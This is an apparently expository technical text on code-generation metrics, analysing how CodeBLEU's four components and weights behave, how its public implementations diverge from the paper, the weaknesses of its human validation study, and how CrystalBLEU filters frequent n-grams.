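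The data-flow match is meant to catch errors such as returning `a + a`. A candidate with this error has the same syntax tree as the reference, but the candidate has no link for `b` in the return statement, so at most three of the four links match.

The version that stores the sum in `s` also scores better here than on the other components. It has all four of the reference's links, plus one into `s` and one from `s` to the return statement, so it scores 4/4. Swapping the reference and the candidate would lower the score to 4/6, or 0.67, because the shorter version has only four of the longer one's six links.

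### The paper's worked examples

In one of two examples that Ren and colleagues work through, the candidate is a Java method with four mistakes: it converts the result to `float` instead of `int`, uses an undeclared variable `c` where the reference has `d`, writes the constant 0 as `0.0`, and lacks the closing brace. BLEU is 75.43 and the weighted match is 74.91. The candidate matches 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees, for a score of 61.90, and two of its three data-flow links, for a score of 66.67. The missing link is for `c`, whose value has no earlier source. CodeBLEU is the mean of the four components, 69.73, which is 5.7 points below BLEU.

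The other candidate differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable, so it is correct. According to the text, BLEU is 75.71, the weighted match is 76.46, and the tree and data-flow matches are both 100, for a CodeBLEU of 88.04. The figure's caption gives a BLEU of 68.14 and a CodeBLEU of 83.97 for the same pair. The components in the text average 88.04, so the caption probably has numbers from an earlier version.

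The two BLEU scores are nearly equal, but CodeBLEU scores the correct program 18 points higher than the faulty one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the tree and data-flow matches. However, Ren and colleagues designed these examples themselves, and the faulty program's mistakes can show up in a tree or data-flow graph. They are a wrong type, an undeclared variable and a missing brace, all different from the mistake in Candidate A.

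### What the added components miss

The table has the scores of four candidates for the addition task.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | Weighted match | Tree match | Data-flow match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (`-` for `+`) | no | 0.82 | 31/32 | 9/9 | 4/4 |
| B (renamed) | yes | 0.28 | 28/32 | 9/9 | 4/4 |
| Sum stored in `s` | yes | 0.58 | 32/41 | 5/9 | 4/4 |
| `div` | no | 0 | 26/32 | 9/9 | 4/4 |

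Candidate A scores at least as high as candidate B on every component, so no choice of the four weights makes CodeBLEU rank the correct program above the wrong one. At best the two tie, if BLEU and the weighted match have zero weight. The `div` function does something else, yet it scores perfectly on both structural components and averages 0.70 across all four.

The main reason is that both structural scores ignore operators. Operators are leaves of the syntax tree, so the tree match drops them, and the data flow does not record them. Swapping `<` for `<=`, `&&` for `||`, or `+` for `/` therefore changes neither score. Both scores also ignore the values of constants. In an example from Gros and colleagues, replacing `+` with `*` and 0 with 1 turns a sum into a factorial, but the tree and data-flow matches stay at 1.

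Function names are leaves too, so `list.add(x)` and `list.remove(x)` have the same tree once the leaves are removed, and `x` gets its value from the same place in both. A wrong library call like this affects only BLEU and the weighted match, where a function name has a fifth of the weight of `return`.

The order of operands also doesn't affect the three added components. If the reference returns `a - b` and the candidate returns `b - a`, the tokens, the tree and the data-flow links are the same, so all three components are 1. Only BLEU is lower, at 0.73.

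Data flow might be expected to do better with the order of statements, since it records which variables depend on which. But it drops the position of each link, and that loses information. Suppose `a` and `x` are parameters:

```
Reference:  x = a ; y = x ; return y ;
Candidate:  y = x ; x = a ; return y ;
```

The reference returns the value of `a`, and the candidate returns the original value of `x`. In both programs, `x` comes from `a` and `y` comes from `x`, so every link in the reference has a match in the candidate. The trees are also the same, and the tokens differ only in their order. The three added components are again 1, and only BLEU is lower.

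### Added code is almost free

The syntax-tree and data-flow scores both divide by the number of items in the reference, so they measure recall, while BLEU measures precision. Extra items in the candidate don't increase the denominator, and neither score has a length penalty.

Extra code often doesn't lower the data-flow match score. For example, adding an unused variable to the addition function leaves the score at 4/4. But a new variable near the top of a program changes the number of every variable after it. Links between two different variables, such as `var_2` from `var_0`, may then fail to match, which lowers the score.

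The tree match is a little stricter. A statement inserted into a block changes that block's subtree and all the larger ones around it, which is why the unused variable reduced the score to 6/9. Extra code outside the function lowers the score much less. If a model writes the correct addition function and then adds others, only the subtree for the whole file changes, so the score is 8/9 whether it adds one function or fifty.

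BLEU and the weighted match do fall when a candidate is too long. Printing the addition function twice gives a program that does not compile. Its BLEU is 0.47 and its weighted match is 0.50, but its tree match is 8/9 and its data-flow match is 1, so the mean of the four scores is 0.72.

### How the public code differs from the paper

Most researchers who report CodeBLEU run an existing implementation rather than write their own from the formulas. The original code is part of *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a benchmark of ten programming-related tasks and 14 datasets. This code differs from the CodeBLEU paper in several places, sometimes substantially.

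| Candidate | Component | Paper's definition | CodeXGLUE code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (`-` for `+`) | weighted match | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| B (renamed) | weighted match | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Function printed twice | weighted match | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| `return a + 1 ;` as the body | tree match | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The values in the right-hand column are hand calculations too, from the formulas in the code and the C syntax tree above.

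For the **weighted match**, Microsoft's main program, *calc_code_bleu.py*, gives keywords a weight of 1 and other tokens 0.2, the same ratio as in the paper. But the module that uses these weights applies them only to 1-grams, and not to the 2- to 4-grams it also matches, so the result is close to ordinary BLEU. For candidate B, the keyword weights raise the score from 0.276 to 0.286. Salesforce distributes the same module with its code model CodeT5.

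The module also divides by the reference's n-grams instead of the candidate's. This makes the weighted match a recall measure as well, so BLEU is the only component that penalizes extra code. With these formulas, the function printed twice has a CodeBLEU of 0.84 instead of 0.72.

The paper's examples were probably computed this way, because the weighted match is within a point of BLEU in both. The only change in candidate B is a variable name, so a score based on 1-grams alone should be much higher than BLEU.

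A smaller oddity is that an exact copy of a short reference can score below 1. The module keeps the denominator at 1 or above, but four tokens that aren't keywords have a total weight of only 0.8, so an exact copy of the line `x = y ;` gets a weighted match of 0.95.

The code also splits programs at spaces, so in `int add(int a, int b)` it does not recognize the second `int` as a keyword.

Microsoft's *syntax match* module represents each subtree as a string that lists its node types in nested brackets. For `a + b`, leaving out some labels, this is `(binary_expression (identifier) (identifier))`. The string omits operators and the text of names, as in the paper's definition, but it keeps the types of many leaves. Suppose the reference returns `a + b` and the candidate returns `a + 1`. The second `identifier` becomes `number_literal`, which makes no difference under the paper's definition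 because both are leaves. In the code, the binary expression and the four subtrees that contain it no longer match, and the score is 4/9. The code's stricter comparison is better here because a constant in place of a parameter is usually a mistake.

In another respect, the module is more lenient than the paper's formula, which clips the matches. The module only checks whether each reference subtree occurs anywhere in the candidate. If the reference calls `print` ten times with one variable each and the candidate does so once, all ten calls count as found. Only the subtrees that contain the whole sequence of calls fail to match.

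**Data-flow match.** Microsoft's data-flow module clips its matches, but it first discards variables that have no source and that nothing refers to. This can hide the kind of mistake the component is meant to detect. Suppose a function has parameters `a` and `b`, and the reference returns `a` while the candidate returns `b`. The module drops the unused parameter from each program and renames the remaining one `var_0`, so the two data flows are identical and the score is 1.

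The module can also miss a real match. If a variable has several sources, as `s` does in `s = a + b`, the module collects their names in a Python set. The comparison depends on the order of these names, which is arbitrary in a set and can change between runs. A candidate that differs from the reference only in its variable names can therefore score below 1 on some runs.

### Code that does not parse, and references without data flow

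A candidate with a syntax error still gets a syntax-tree match score. Tree-sitter marks the part it cannot parse and builds a tree from the rest, which is how the Java method without a closing brace could match 13 subtrees. CodeBLEU therefore does not require code that compiles, although an error can keep every subtree that contains it from matching.

If data-flow extraction fails with an error, the module treats the program as having no data flow. A candidate that fails this way scores 0 on that item. If a reference fails, the module drops the item from the corpus-level total without warning, so the score covers fewer programs than the test set contains.

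Some programs have no data flow. The Java statement `System . out . println ( "hello" ) ;` uses no variable whose value comes from anywhere else. In a large test set, items like this have no effect on the data-flow match. But if no reference in the test set has any data flow, the module returns 0 and prints a warning that suggests ignoring the component. For a snippet-level score, the test set is a single program, so an exact copy of the `println` line gets 1 on the other three components and 0 on data flow, for a CodeBLEU of 0.75. Anyone who averages snippet-level scores without noticing the warning will underrate every system on such items.

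Several other problems concern the way the code reads its input:

- The main program expects one program per line. Java and C# work well in this format because line breaks seldom matter in them. Python uses line breaks and indentation to mark the structure of a program, so most functions do not survive being put on one line.
- Both structural modules remove comments by Java's rules, whatever the language. In Java `//` starts a comment, but in Python it is integer division, so the rest of the line disappears before parsing. Real Python comments, which start with `#`, stay in.
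- The main program has an option for several reference files, but an internal check stops it if there is more than one. The structural modules do accept several references, but they add up the results for all of them instead of choosing the best. If the references are the addition function and the version with `s`, an exact copy of the former matches 9 of 9 subtrees in one and 5 of 11 in the other. Its tree match is 14/20, or 0.70, while its BLEU is 1.

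### Languages and later versions

CodeXGLUE's implementation of CodeBLEU supports seven languages: Java, JavaScript, C#, PHP, Go, Python and Ruby. Adding another requires a keyword list, a tree-sitter grammar and a function that extracts data flow from the parsed syntax trees. The function is the most work because each language has its own forms of assignment, loop and declaration.

An unofficial Python package, codebleu, extends the original code. Version 0.8.0, from November 2026, also covers C, C++, Rust, TypeScript, TSX (TypeScript with embedded markup) and Fortran. According to its documentation, the data-flow extractors are approximations and do not implement every language rule that a compiler does. For example, the package uses its JavaScript extractor for TypeScript.

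The package's documentation includes an example in Python:

```
Reference:  def sum ( first , second ) : return second + first
Candidate:  def add ( a , b ) : return a + b
```

(In the original, a line break follows each colon.) The candidate uses different names and adds the parameters in the opposite order. Its tree and data-flow matches are both 1.0, its BLEU is 0.10, and its weighted match is 0.75. The weighted match agrees with the paper's formula: `def` and `return` contribute 10 of the candidate's total weight of 20, and five other matching tokens bring the sum to 15. With the n-gram method in CodeXGLUE's code, the weighted match for the same pair is only 0.11. CodeBLEU is 0.71 with the package and would be 0.55 with the older method. This 16-point gap comes entirely from the software and is larger than most differences between the systems that researchers compare.

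The parser can also change a score, because a new version of a tree-sitter grammar may divide the same program into different nodes and so change the number of subtrees. The package's documentation recommends recording the versions of CodeBLEU, tree-sitter and the grammar with the results, much as SacreBLEU's version string does for BLEU. If a paper reports only "CodeBLEU", readers can't tell which of these definitions it used and can't safely compare its scores with those from another implementation.

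## How CodeBLEU weights its parts and how it was validated

A CodeBLEU score also depends on how much weight each of the four components gets. Both common settings come from Ren and colleagues. Their worked examples and main results use equal weights of 0.25. For general use, however, they recommend giving four fifths of the weight to the two structural components:

$$0.1\,\text{BLEU} + 0.1\,M_{\text{key}} + 0.4\,M_{\text{tree}} + 0.4\,M_{\text{flow}}$$

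The software follows this recommendation only if the user sets the weights. The codebleu package and the copy of Microsoft's scoring program on the code-sharing site Hugging Face both give each component a weight of 0.25 by default. But Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues define CodeBLEU with the recommended weights, and Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) adopt them in *PROBE*, a benchmark of language models in five programming languages, because of the original human study. Two papers can therefore both follow Ren and colleagues but compute different scores for the same code.

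For candidate A, which subtracts instead of adding, the total is 0.25 × (0.82 + 0.97 + 1 + 1) = 0.95 with equal weights. With the recommended weights it is 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.98. The table gives both totals for all four candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Equal weights | Recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (`-` for `+`) | no | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| B (renamed) | yes | 0.79 | 0.92 |
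| Sum stored in `s` | yes | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| `div` | no | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Candidate A stays ahead of candidate B, although its lead shrinks from 0.16 to 0.06. The recommended weights also wrongly place the `div` function, which divides, above the correct version that stores its sum in `s`. `div` leads by 0.12 because its structure is identical to the reference's, whereas with equal weights it scores slightly lower than the correct version.

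The recommended weights widen the gap between the faulty and correct Java examples in the CodeBLEU paper. The faulty method's score falls from 69.73 to 66.46, while the score of the correct method, which has a renamed variable, rises from 88.04 to 95.22.

CodeBLEU totals computed with different weights are not comparable. No fixed correction converts one into the other, because changing the weights raises the score of `div` by 18 points but lowers that of the faulty Java method by 3. If a paper publishes the four component scores, readers can compute either total.

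### The human study

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes CodeBLEU as the most widely adopted static metric for code (one that does not run the program). The original evidence for it is a comparison of its scores with programmers' ratings on three tasks: writing Java methods from documentation (text-to-code), translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions.

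Ren and colleagues compared four systems each on text-to-code and translation, and three on bug fixing. One of the four translation systems was a group of human programmers. They computed the metric scores on 500 randomly chosen test items per task. Ten judges who knew Java and C# rated the systems' outputs for 50 randomly chosen inputs on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The rating software shuffled the order of the systems, and all judges saw the outputs in the same order.

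The design closely follows the one that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues used for translations in *BLEU* (2002). They also used 10 judges per group, the same rating scale and 50 source sentences. Across five systems, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers and 0.96 with those of bilingual judges.

Ren and colleagues do not define the grades further, so it is unclear how a judge would have graded a nearly correct program that fails to compile. They also do not report how well the judges agreed.

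### Are the score differences stable?

Some systems had similar CodeBLEU scores, so Ren and colleagues checked whether the differences could be due to the choice of test items. They divided the 500 items into 20 blocks of 25, computed CodeBLEU for each block, and used a paired t-test to compare each system with the next-best one. The t-statistic is the mean difference over the 20 blocks divided by the standard error of that mean, and a value of 1.7 or more is significant at the 95% level. All eight comparisons were significant, with values from 2.1 to 38.

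Pairing makes the test sensitive to small differences. In translation, the best model averaged 81.55 over the blocks and the human programmers averaged 83.26. Both scores had a standard deviation of more than 6 points, far more than the 1.71-point gap. But a block of hard items lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less. The t-statistic of 5.2 implies that this difference had a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

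These results are good evidence that CodeBLEU would usually rank the same systems in the same order on another 500 items of the same kind. Because the calculation does not use the human ratings, the results are no evidence that the higher-scoring system writes better code. A metric that only counted tokens would pass the test if one system consistently wrote longer programs than another. If one system always made candidate A's mistake and another only renamed variables, CodeBLEU could score the faulty system higher with a very large t-statistic.

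Papineni and colleagues also ran t-tests on the human ratings to see whether the judges really preferred one system to the next. Ren and colleagues report only average ratings. The two weakest text-to-code systems averaged 1.888 and 1.990, and they don't indicate whether such a small difference is more than chance.

### The correlations with ratings

Ren and colleagues tested whether CodeBLEU tracks quality by computing Pearson's correlation between the systems' CodeBLEU scores and their average ratings. They did the same for exact match, BLEU and each of the other components.

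| Metric | Text-to-code | Java to C# | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Weighted match | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Tree match | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data-flow match | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

CodeBLEU correlates better than BLEU with the judges' ratings on all three tasks, and Ren and colleagues call the improvement significant. It also correlates better than exact match on text-to-code and translation. On bug fixing, exact match correlates almost perfectly with the ratings. Ren and colleagues explain that a small bug usually has only one fix, and that the judges graded the outputs accordingly.

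The reported correlation of 0.923 between BLEU and the ratings on bug fixing is probably a mistake. The paper's own BLEU scores and ratings give 0.982. The other eight coefficients for exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU match those calculated from the printed scores to within 0.002. If the scores are right, BLEU correlates slightly better than CodeBLEU on bug fixing, and CodeBLEU's reported 5.6-point advantage there, the largest improvement in the study, does not exist.

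### Three or four data points

However many outputs the judges graded, each coefficient rests on only three or four system averages. These are the figures for text-to-code:

| System | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 12.02 | 3.05 | 18.04 | 1.888 |
| Seq2Action+MAML | 16.82 | 10.50 | 21.71 | 1.990 |
| GPT-2 | 21.18 | 17.35 | 24.95 | 2.558 |
| CodeGPT | 26.45 | 20.10 | 30.96 | 3.125 |

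(GPT-2 is a general language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, and CodeGPT is a version with additional training on Java code.)

All three metrics rank the four systems in the same order as the judges. The same is true for translation and bug fixing, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are 1 for every metric on every task. BLEU, or even exact match, would have been enough to identify the best system. Pearson's coefficient differs between the metrics only because their scores are spaced differently.

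With so few systems, that spacing is weak evidence. Leaving Seq2Seq out of the table raises BLEU's correlation to 0.998 and CodeBLEU's to only 0.985, which puts BLEU ahead. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports a more extreme case in German-to-English translation. BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

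High coefficients are also common by chance in such small samples. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.950 over four systems and 0.997 over three. CodeBLEU's correlations are significant for text-to-code and translation, which is some evidence that it rises with quality there. Its correlation of 0.979 on bug fixing is not significant, because three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a coefficient at least that far from zero about 13% of the time.

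The claim that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU needs a separate test that compares the two correlations. Mathur and colleagues describe Williams' test, the usual choice in machine translation, which accounts for the correlation between two metrics scored on the same systems. Applied to the printed scores, it gives a p-value of about 0.76 for text-to-code and 0.28 for code translation, so gaps at least this large would be common even if the two metrics were equally good. The test needs at least four systems, so it cannot be applied to bug fixing, which has fewer.

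A metric also tends to correlate better with human ratings when the systems compared differ widely in quality. In Mathur and colleagues' data for English-to-Kazakh translation, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 after they removed two systems that were far from the rest in quality. On text-to-code, CodeBLEU's scores range from 18 to 31, and a correlation over such a wide range is little help in judging whether a gain of one point is real.

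### Do the components need each other?

Ren and colleagues tested the components by correlating each one separately with the ratings. They call this an ablation study, but an ablation usually removes one part at a time to see how much worse the whole performs. Their study therefore does not show how CodeBLEU would perform without, say, the weighted match.

On text-to-code, the tree match alone has a correlation of 0.985, higher than CodeBLEU's with either set of weights, and it is also higher on translation. The data-flow match alone has a higher correlation than equal-weight CodeBLEU on all three tasks. The keyword-weighted match correlates slightly less well than ordinary BLEU on text-to-code and translation, but it is the best component on bug fixing, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the many keyword and naming errors in that data.

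These gaps are as uncertain as the one between BLEU and CodeBLEU, so they do not prove that the tree match is the better metric, and they do not support combining the components either. The case for combining them rests on the argument that each detects mistakes the others miss.

The tree match correlates well even though it gives candidate A, candidate B and `div` the same perfect score, probably because the study compares averages over whole systems. A better model tends to match the reference more closely in tokens, structure and data flow, so almost any similarity measure will rise with model quality. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the measure can distinguish a good program from a bad one.

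### Where the recommended weights come from

Ren and colleagues tried seven settings. They started with weights of 0.4 each for BLEU and the weighted match and 0.1 each for the tree and data-flow matches. They then moved 0.05 at a time from each token-based component to each structural one, until the weights were reversed. The correlation with the ratings rose on all three tasks, but most of the rise came before the weights were equal. Going from equal weights to the recommended setting raised the correlation by only 0.004 on text-to-code, 0.005 on translation and 0.001 on bug fixing.

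The recommended setting is the last of the seven, so the best weights might lie beyond the range tested. Each setting also weighted the two token-based components equally and the two structural components equally. Ren and colleagues mention one exception, for bug fixing, where weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 gave a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.980 for the recommended weights. They still preferred the recommended ones for general use because they expected the structural components to agree better with human ratings.

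The CodeBLEU paper chose its weights using the same systems and ratings on which it reports the improved correlations. A fair test would use those weights on new systems, because four adjustable weights can fit so little data very closely. If negative weights were allowed, some combination of the four components would almost always correlate perfectly with the ratings of four systems, whether or not it worked on a fifth.

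Other uses can lead to other weights. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) uses CodeBLEU to help choose among several generated programs. Changing from equal weights to 0.5 each for the tree and data-flow matches, and zero for the token-based components, raised the method's accuracy on HumanEval from 85.4% to 89.0%, or six more of the 164 problems. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.5%. With the new weights, candidate A, candidate B and `div` would all get a CodeBLEU of 1.

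## How CrystalBLEU removes n-grams that all programs share

CodeBLEU adds scores for structure to BLEU. CrystalBLEU, which Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel introduced in 2022, instead keeps BLEU's formula but ignores n-grams that are so common in a language that unrelated programs share them. Eghbali and Pradel call these trivially shared n-grams.

### Why unrelated programs overlap

Eghbali and Pradel give two reasons for the overlap: verbose syntax and coding conventions. The effect of syntax is visible in the `div` function, which divides where the reference adds:

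```
Reference:  int add ( int a , int b ) { return a + b ; }
div:        int div ( int p , int q ) { return p / q ; }
```

The two functions share no names or operators. But C requires a type before each parameter, brackets around the parameters, braces around the body and a semicolon after the statement, so 10 of `div`'s 16 tokens and 5 of its 15 2-grams match the reference.

Unrelated English sentences usually have much less in common than unrelated programs do. For example, "A storm damaged the roof of our school." and "The committee will meet again after the holidays." share only the word "the" and the full stop, and they have no 2-grams in common.

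Eghbali and Pradel compared English and French text with Java, Python and C code. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) also report, in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, that code is much more repetitive than natural language, even after allowing for its simpler syntax. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) explains that this allowance matters because a strict grammar leaves a writer fewer choices, which might account for all of the repetition. Any repetition that remains after correcting for grammar may well come from programmers' habits.

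Casalnuovo and colleagues tested this by rewriting expressions without changing their meaning. The rewritten forms were generally less common in real code than the originals. Most programmers write `i + 1`, for instance, although `1 + i` is equally valid. A filter made only of keywords and punctuation would miss such habits, so Eghbali and Pradel count n-grams in real programs instead.

### The algorithm

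The project page for *CrystalBLEU* gives the procedure as a few lines of Python. It has four steps:

1. Split a collection of code in the same language into tokens.
2. Count all of its n-grams from one to four tokens long.
3. Put the k most frequent n-grams on a list, whatever their length. The example on the project page uses k = 500.
4. Compute BLEU as usual, but skip every n-gram on the list.

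The clipped precision for n-grams of length n becomes

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g \notin S_k} \text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{g \notin S_k} \text{Count}(g)}$$

where g runs over the candidate's distinct n-grams of length n, and S_k is the list. The geometric mean and the brevity penalty stay the same. Because the filter applies to both the numerator and the denominator, an exact copy of the reference still scores 1, provided that it has n-grams of every length left.

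A token on the list can still count as part of a longer n-gram. If `return` is on the list but `return a` is not, CrystalBLEU ignores the single token but still counts the pair. An n-gram is never more frequent than the shorter n-grams inside it, so if an n-gram is on the list, the shorter ones are too, unless a tie at the cut-off leaves one out.

Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, write the filter as a subtraction of sets, which is a compact way to put it:

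$$G_n^*(C) = G_n(C) \setminus F_n$$

G_n(C) stands for the n-grams of program C, and F_n for the frequent n-grams. BLEU clips matches using the number of times each n-gram occurs, which an ordinary set does not record.

CrystalBLEU adds little computation. Each token in the corpus starts at most four n-grams, so a corpus of a million tokens has about four million to count. Researchers need to count them only once per language, because they can save the list and reuse it. Scoring then requires one lookup per n-gram and no parser.

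The package's documentation has changed in a way that could affect results. The example on the page for version 0.1 of *CrystalBLEU* on PyPI, the Python package index, counts the items of the tokenized corpus directly, without first extracting n-grams. If those items are single tokens, the resulting list contains no n-grams longer than one token. It also stores the tokens as plain text, while the newer example stores each single token as a one-item tuple. The scoring function may then find no matches in the list and return ordinary BLEU without warning.

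### The filter on the running example

A real list would come from a large corpus. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the list for C has only 14 entries:

- the tokens `int`, `(`, `)`, `{`, `}`, `;`, `,` and `return`
- the 2-grams `( int`, `, int`, `) {`, `{ return` and `; }`
- the 3-gram `) { return`

Ten of candidate A's 16 tokens are on the list. The six that remain are `add`, `a`, `b`, `a`, `-` and `b`, and five of them match. The filter also removes five matching 2-grams and one matching 3-gram. CrystalBLEU for candidate A is therefore

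$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{8}{10}\cdot\frac{10}{13}\cdot\frac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.77$$

The wrong operator now counts as one token in six instead of one in sixteen, which lowers the score from 0.82.

| Candidate | Correct? | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU | CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (`-` for `+`) | no | 5/6 | 8/10 | 10/13 | 9/13 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
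| B (renamed) | yes | 2/6 | 2/10 | 2/13 | 1/13 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sum stored in `s` | yes | 6/9 | 9/16 | 10/19 | 8/18 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| `div` | no | 0/6 | 0/10 | 0/13 | 0/13 | 0 | 0 |

For `div`, the filter works as Eghbali and Pradel intended. Its BLEU was already 0, but only because it shares no 4-gram with the reference. With 1-grams and 2-grams alone, BLEU would be √(10/16 × 5/15), or 0.46, and CrystalBLEU would be 0 because all of the overlap came from C syntax.

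The same filter lowers candidate B's score, because much of what it still shared with the reference was syntax. After filtering, the only single tokens that still match are `add` and `+`. The faulty candidate A scores about 3 times as high as candidate B under BLEU and 4.6 times as high under CrystalBLEU.

The filter removes chance overlap between unrelated programs, but it treats a harmless difference in name the same as a harmful difference in operator. Candidate A's remaining matches are real similarities to the reference. Ebrahim and Joy cite a study of Python programs in which CrystalBLEU failed in the same way on pairs that looked alike but behaved differently.

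Renaming the variables in both programs by order of appearance would give candidate B a score of 1, as it does with BLEU, but the variables in the corpus would have to be renamed the same way. Standard names such as `var_0` would then be among the most frequent tokens in the corpus, so they would probably be on the list of n-grams that CrystalBLEU removes. The names would then no longer count as single tokens, but longer sequences containing them could still show how a program uses its variables.

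### Which corpus to count

An n-gram can be frequent in a language or only in one kind of program. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022), a study of models that edit code, took its lists of frequent n-grams from the training sets of its datasets. Such lists include any boilerplate in the datasets as well as the syntax of the language.

The choice of programs used to compile the list of shared n-grams can make a large difference. ConPlag, one of the datasets that Ebrahim and Joy used, consists of Java solutions from programming contests, where many participants start from a ready-made template. Its creators also published a version with the templates removed by hand, which reduced the average program from 1,085 tokens to 589. A list based on ordinary Java projects might miss much of this template code, while one based on contest solutions would remove more of it.

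The Hearthstone cards from Ling and colleagues' study are a similar case because they share an outline. A list of the most common n-grams in the training cards would remove many n-grams that belong to that outline, and would probably lower the score of a wrong card more than one drawn from general Python code.

But if the corpus is narrow, the list can also include n-grams that matter to the task. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested models that write scripts in Scenic, a small language for describing traffic scenes to a driving simulator. They took the 500 most frequent n-grams from only 116 scripts. Scripts in their full dataset average 32 lines, so the corpus was probably under 4,000 lines. They generated 29 of the dataset's 146 scripts from a single template. Phrases from that template could get onto the list as easily as Scenic's basic syntax, even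 if a model needs them to describe a particular scene correctly.

The corpus and the candidates also need the same tokenizer. If a lexer splits the corpus but a script splits the candidates at spaces, the list has separate entries for `(` and `int`, while the candidate has the single token `add(int`. The filter would then miss syntax it should remove.

The example on the project page treats the corpus as a single sequence of tokens. If the corpus consists of single functions, the end of one function and the start of the next form n-grams such as `} int`. These may be frequent enough to get on the list of n-grams to remove, even though a candidate that is a single function never contains them.

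### How many n-grams to remove

With k = 0, CrystalBLEU is the same as BLEU. As k grows, the list of removed n-grams first includes brackets and keywords, and later the names and expressions that distinguish one program from another. Bauerfeind and colleagues chose 500 on Eghbali and Pradel's recommendation and give 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. Naik used k = 50 for Python. In Eghbali and Pradel's tests, CrystalBLEU distinguished similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and CodeBLEU did.

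Because k is a fixed number of n-grams rather than a share of the corpus, the same value can have different effects in different languages. In a language with little punctuation, fewer of the 500 most common n-grams are syntax, so more of them contain ordinary vocabulary. The range found for Java and C++ is therefore weak evidence of which values suit Scenic or Python.

A longer list can raise some scores and lower others. A real list of 500 would probably include common operators. If `+` and `-` were added to the 14 entries in the example, candidate A's wrong token would no longer count as a 1-gram error. Its 1-gram precision would be 5/5, and its score would rise from 0.77 to 0.81. Candidate B would lose its match on `+`, and its score would fall from 0.17 to 0.15.

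Short variable names are common too. Adding `a`, `b`, `x` and `y` to the list instead would lower candidate A's score to 0.68 and raise candidate B's to 0.22. The single tokens `x` and `y` would no longer count against B, though longer n-grams containing them still would.

Two CrystalBLEU scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same list of excluded n-grams. Reporting only k, the length of the list, is not enough, because the 500 most frequent n-grams can differ between corpora. The simplest solution is to publish the list, which is short enough to include with a study's code.

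### Short snippets

A short snippet may have very little left after filtering. Suppose that the reference and the candidate are two small methods:

```
Reference:  int size ( ) { return n ; }
Candidate:  int count ( ) { return k ; }
```

Seven of the candidate's nine tokens match the reference, and BLEU is 0.37. With the 14-entry list, the only tokens left are `count` and `k`. Neither occurs in the reference, so CrystalBLEU is 0. This score is appropriate if `n` and `k` are different quantities, but if they are two names for the same quantity, the candidate is correct and still gets the lowest possible score.

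Removing the shared n-grams can leave nothing to compare. Both tokens in the line `return ;` are on the list, so even an exact copy has a 1-gram precision of 0/0, which is undefined. An implementation that treats this as zero will give the exact copy a score of 0.

Naik scored the output of ten language models on HumanEval and on 257 tasks from MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The resulting data contain many zeros.

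| Metric | Median score | Mean score | Ties between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.108 | 0.175 | 16.84% |
| CrystalBLEU | 0 | 0.037 | 47.77% |

At least half of the programs got a CrystalBLEU of 0. When Naik compared two models' answers to the same task, their scores were equal almost half of the time, so the metric often didn't show which answer was better. He also found significant differences in average score between fewer pairs of models with CrystalBLEU than with BLEU. On MBPP, the ten averages ranged from 0.032 to 0.317 for BLEU, but only from 0.000 to 0.066 for CrystalBLEU.

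A list of 50 n-grams seems too short to explain all of this, because a program with a matching 4-gram scores 0 only if, for some n-gram length, every match is on the list. The two metrics may also have used different smoothing, which has a large effect on short programs. In either case, CrystalBLEU is more suitable for long programs or whole test sets, where a precision of zero is unlikely.

### Rare n-grams and keywords

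The idea that common n-grams deserve less credit is as old as BLEU's use in translation. In 2002, George Doddington of the US standards institute proposed the NIST metric, which gives each matching n-gram a weight based on how predictable its last word is:

$$\text{Info}(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \log_2 \frac{\text{Count}(w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})}{\text{Count}(w_1 \ldots w_n)}$$

For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words in the reference texts. In a million tokens of code, a bracket that occurs 100,000 times would have a weight of log₂ 10, or 3.3, and a name that occurs 100 times would have one of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3.

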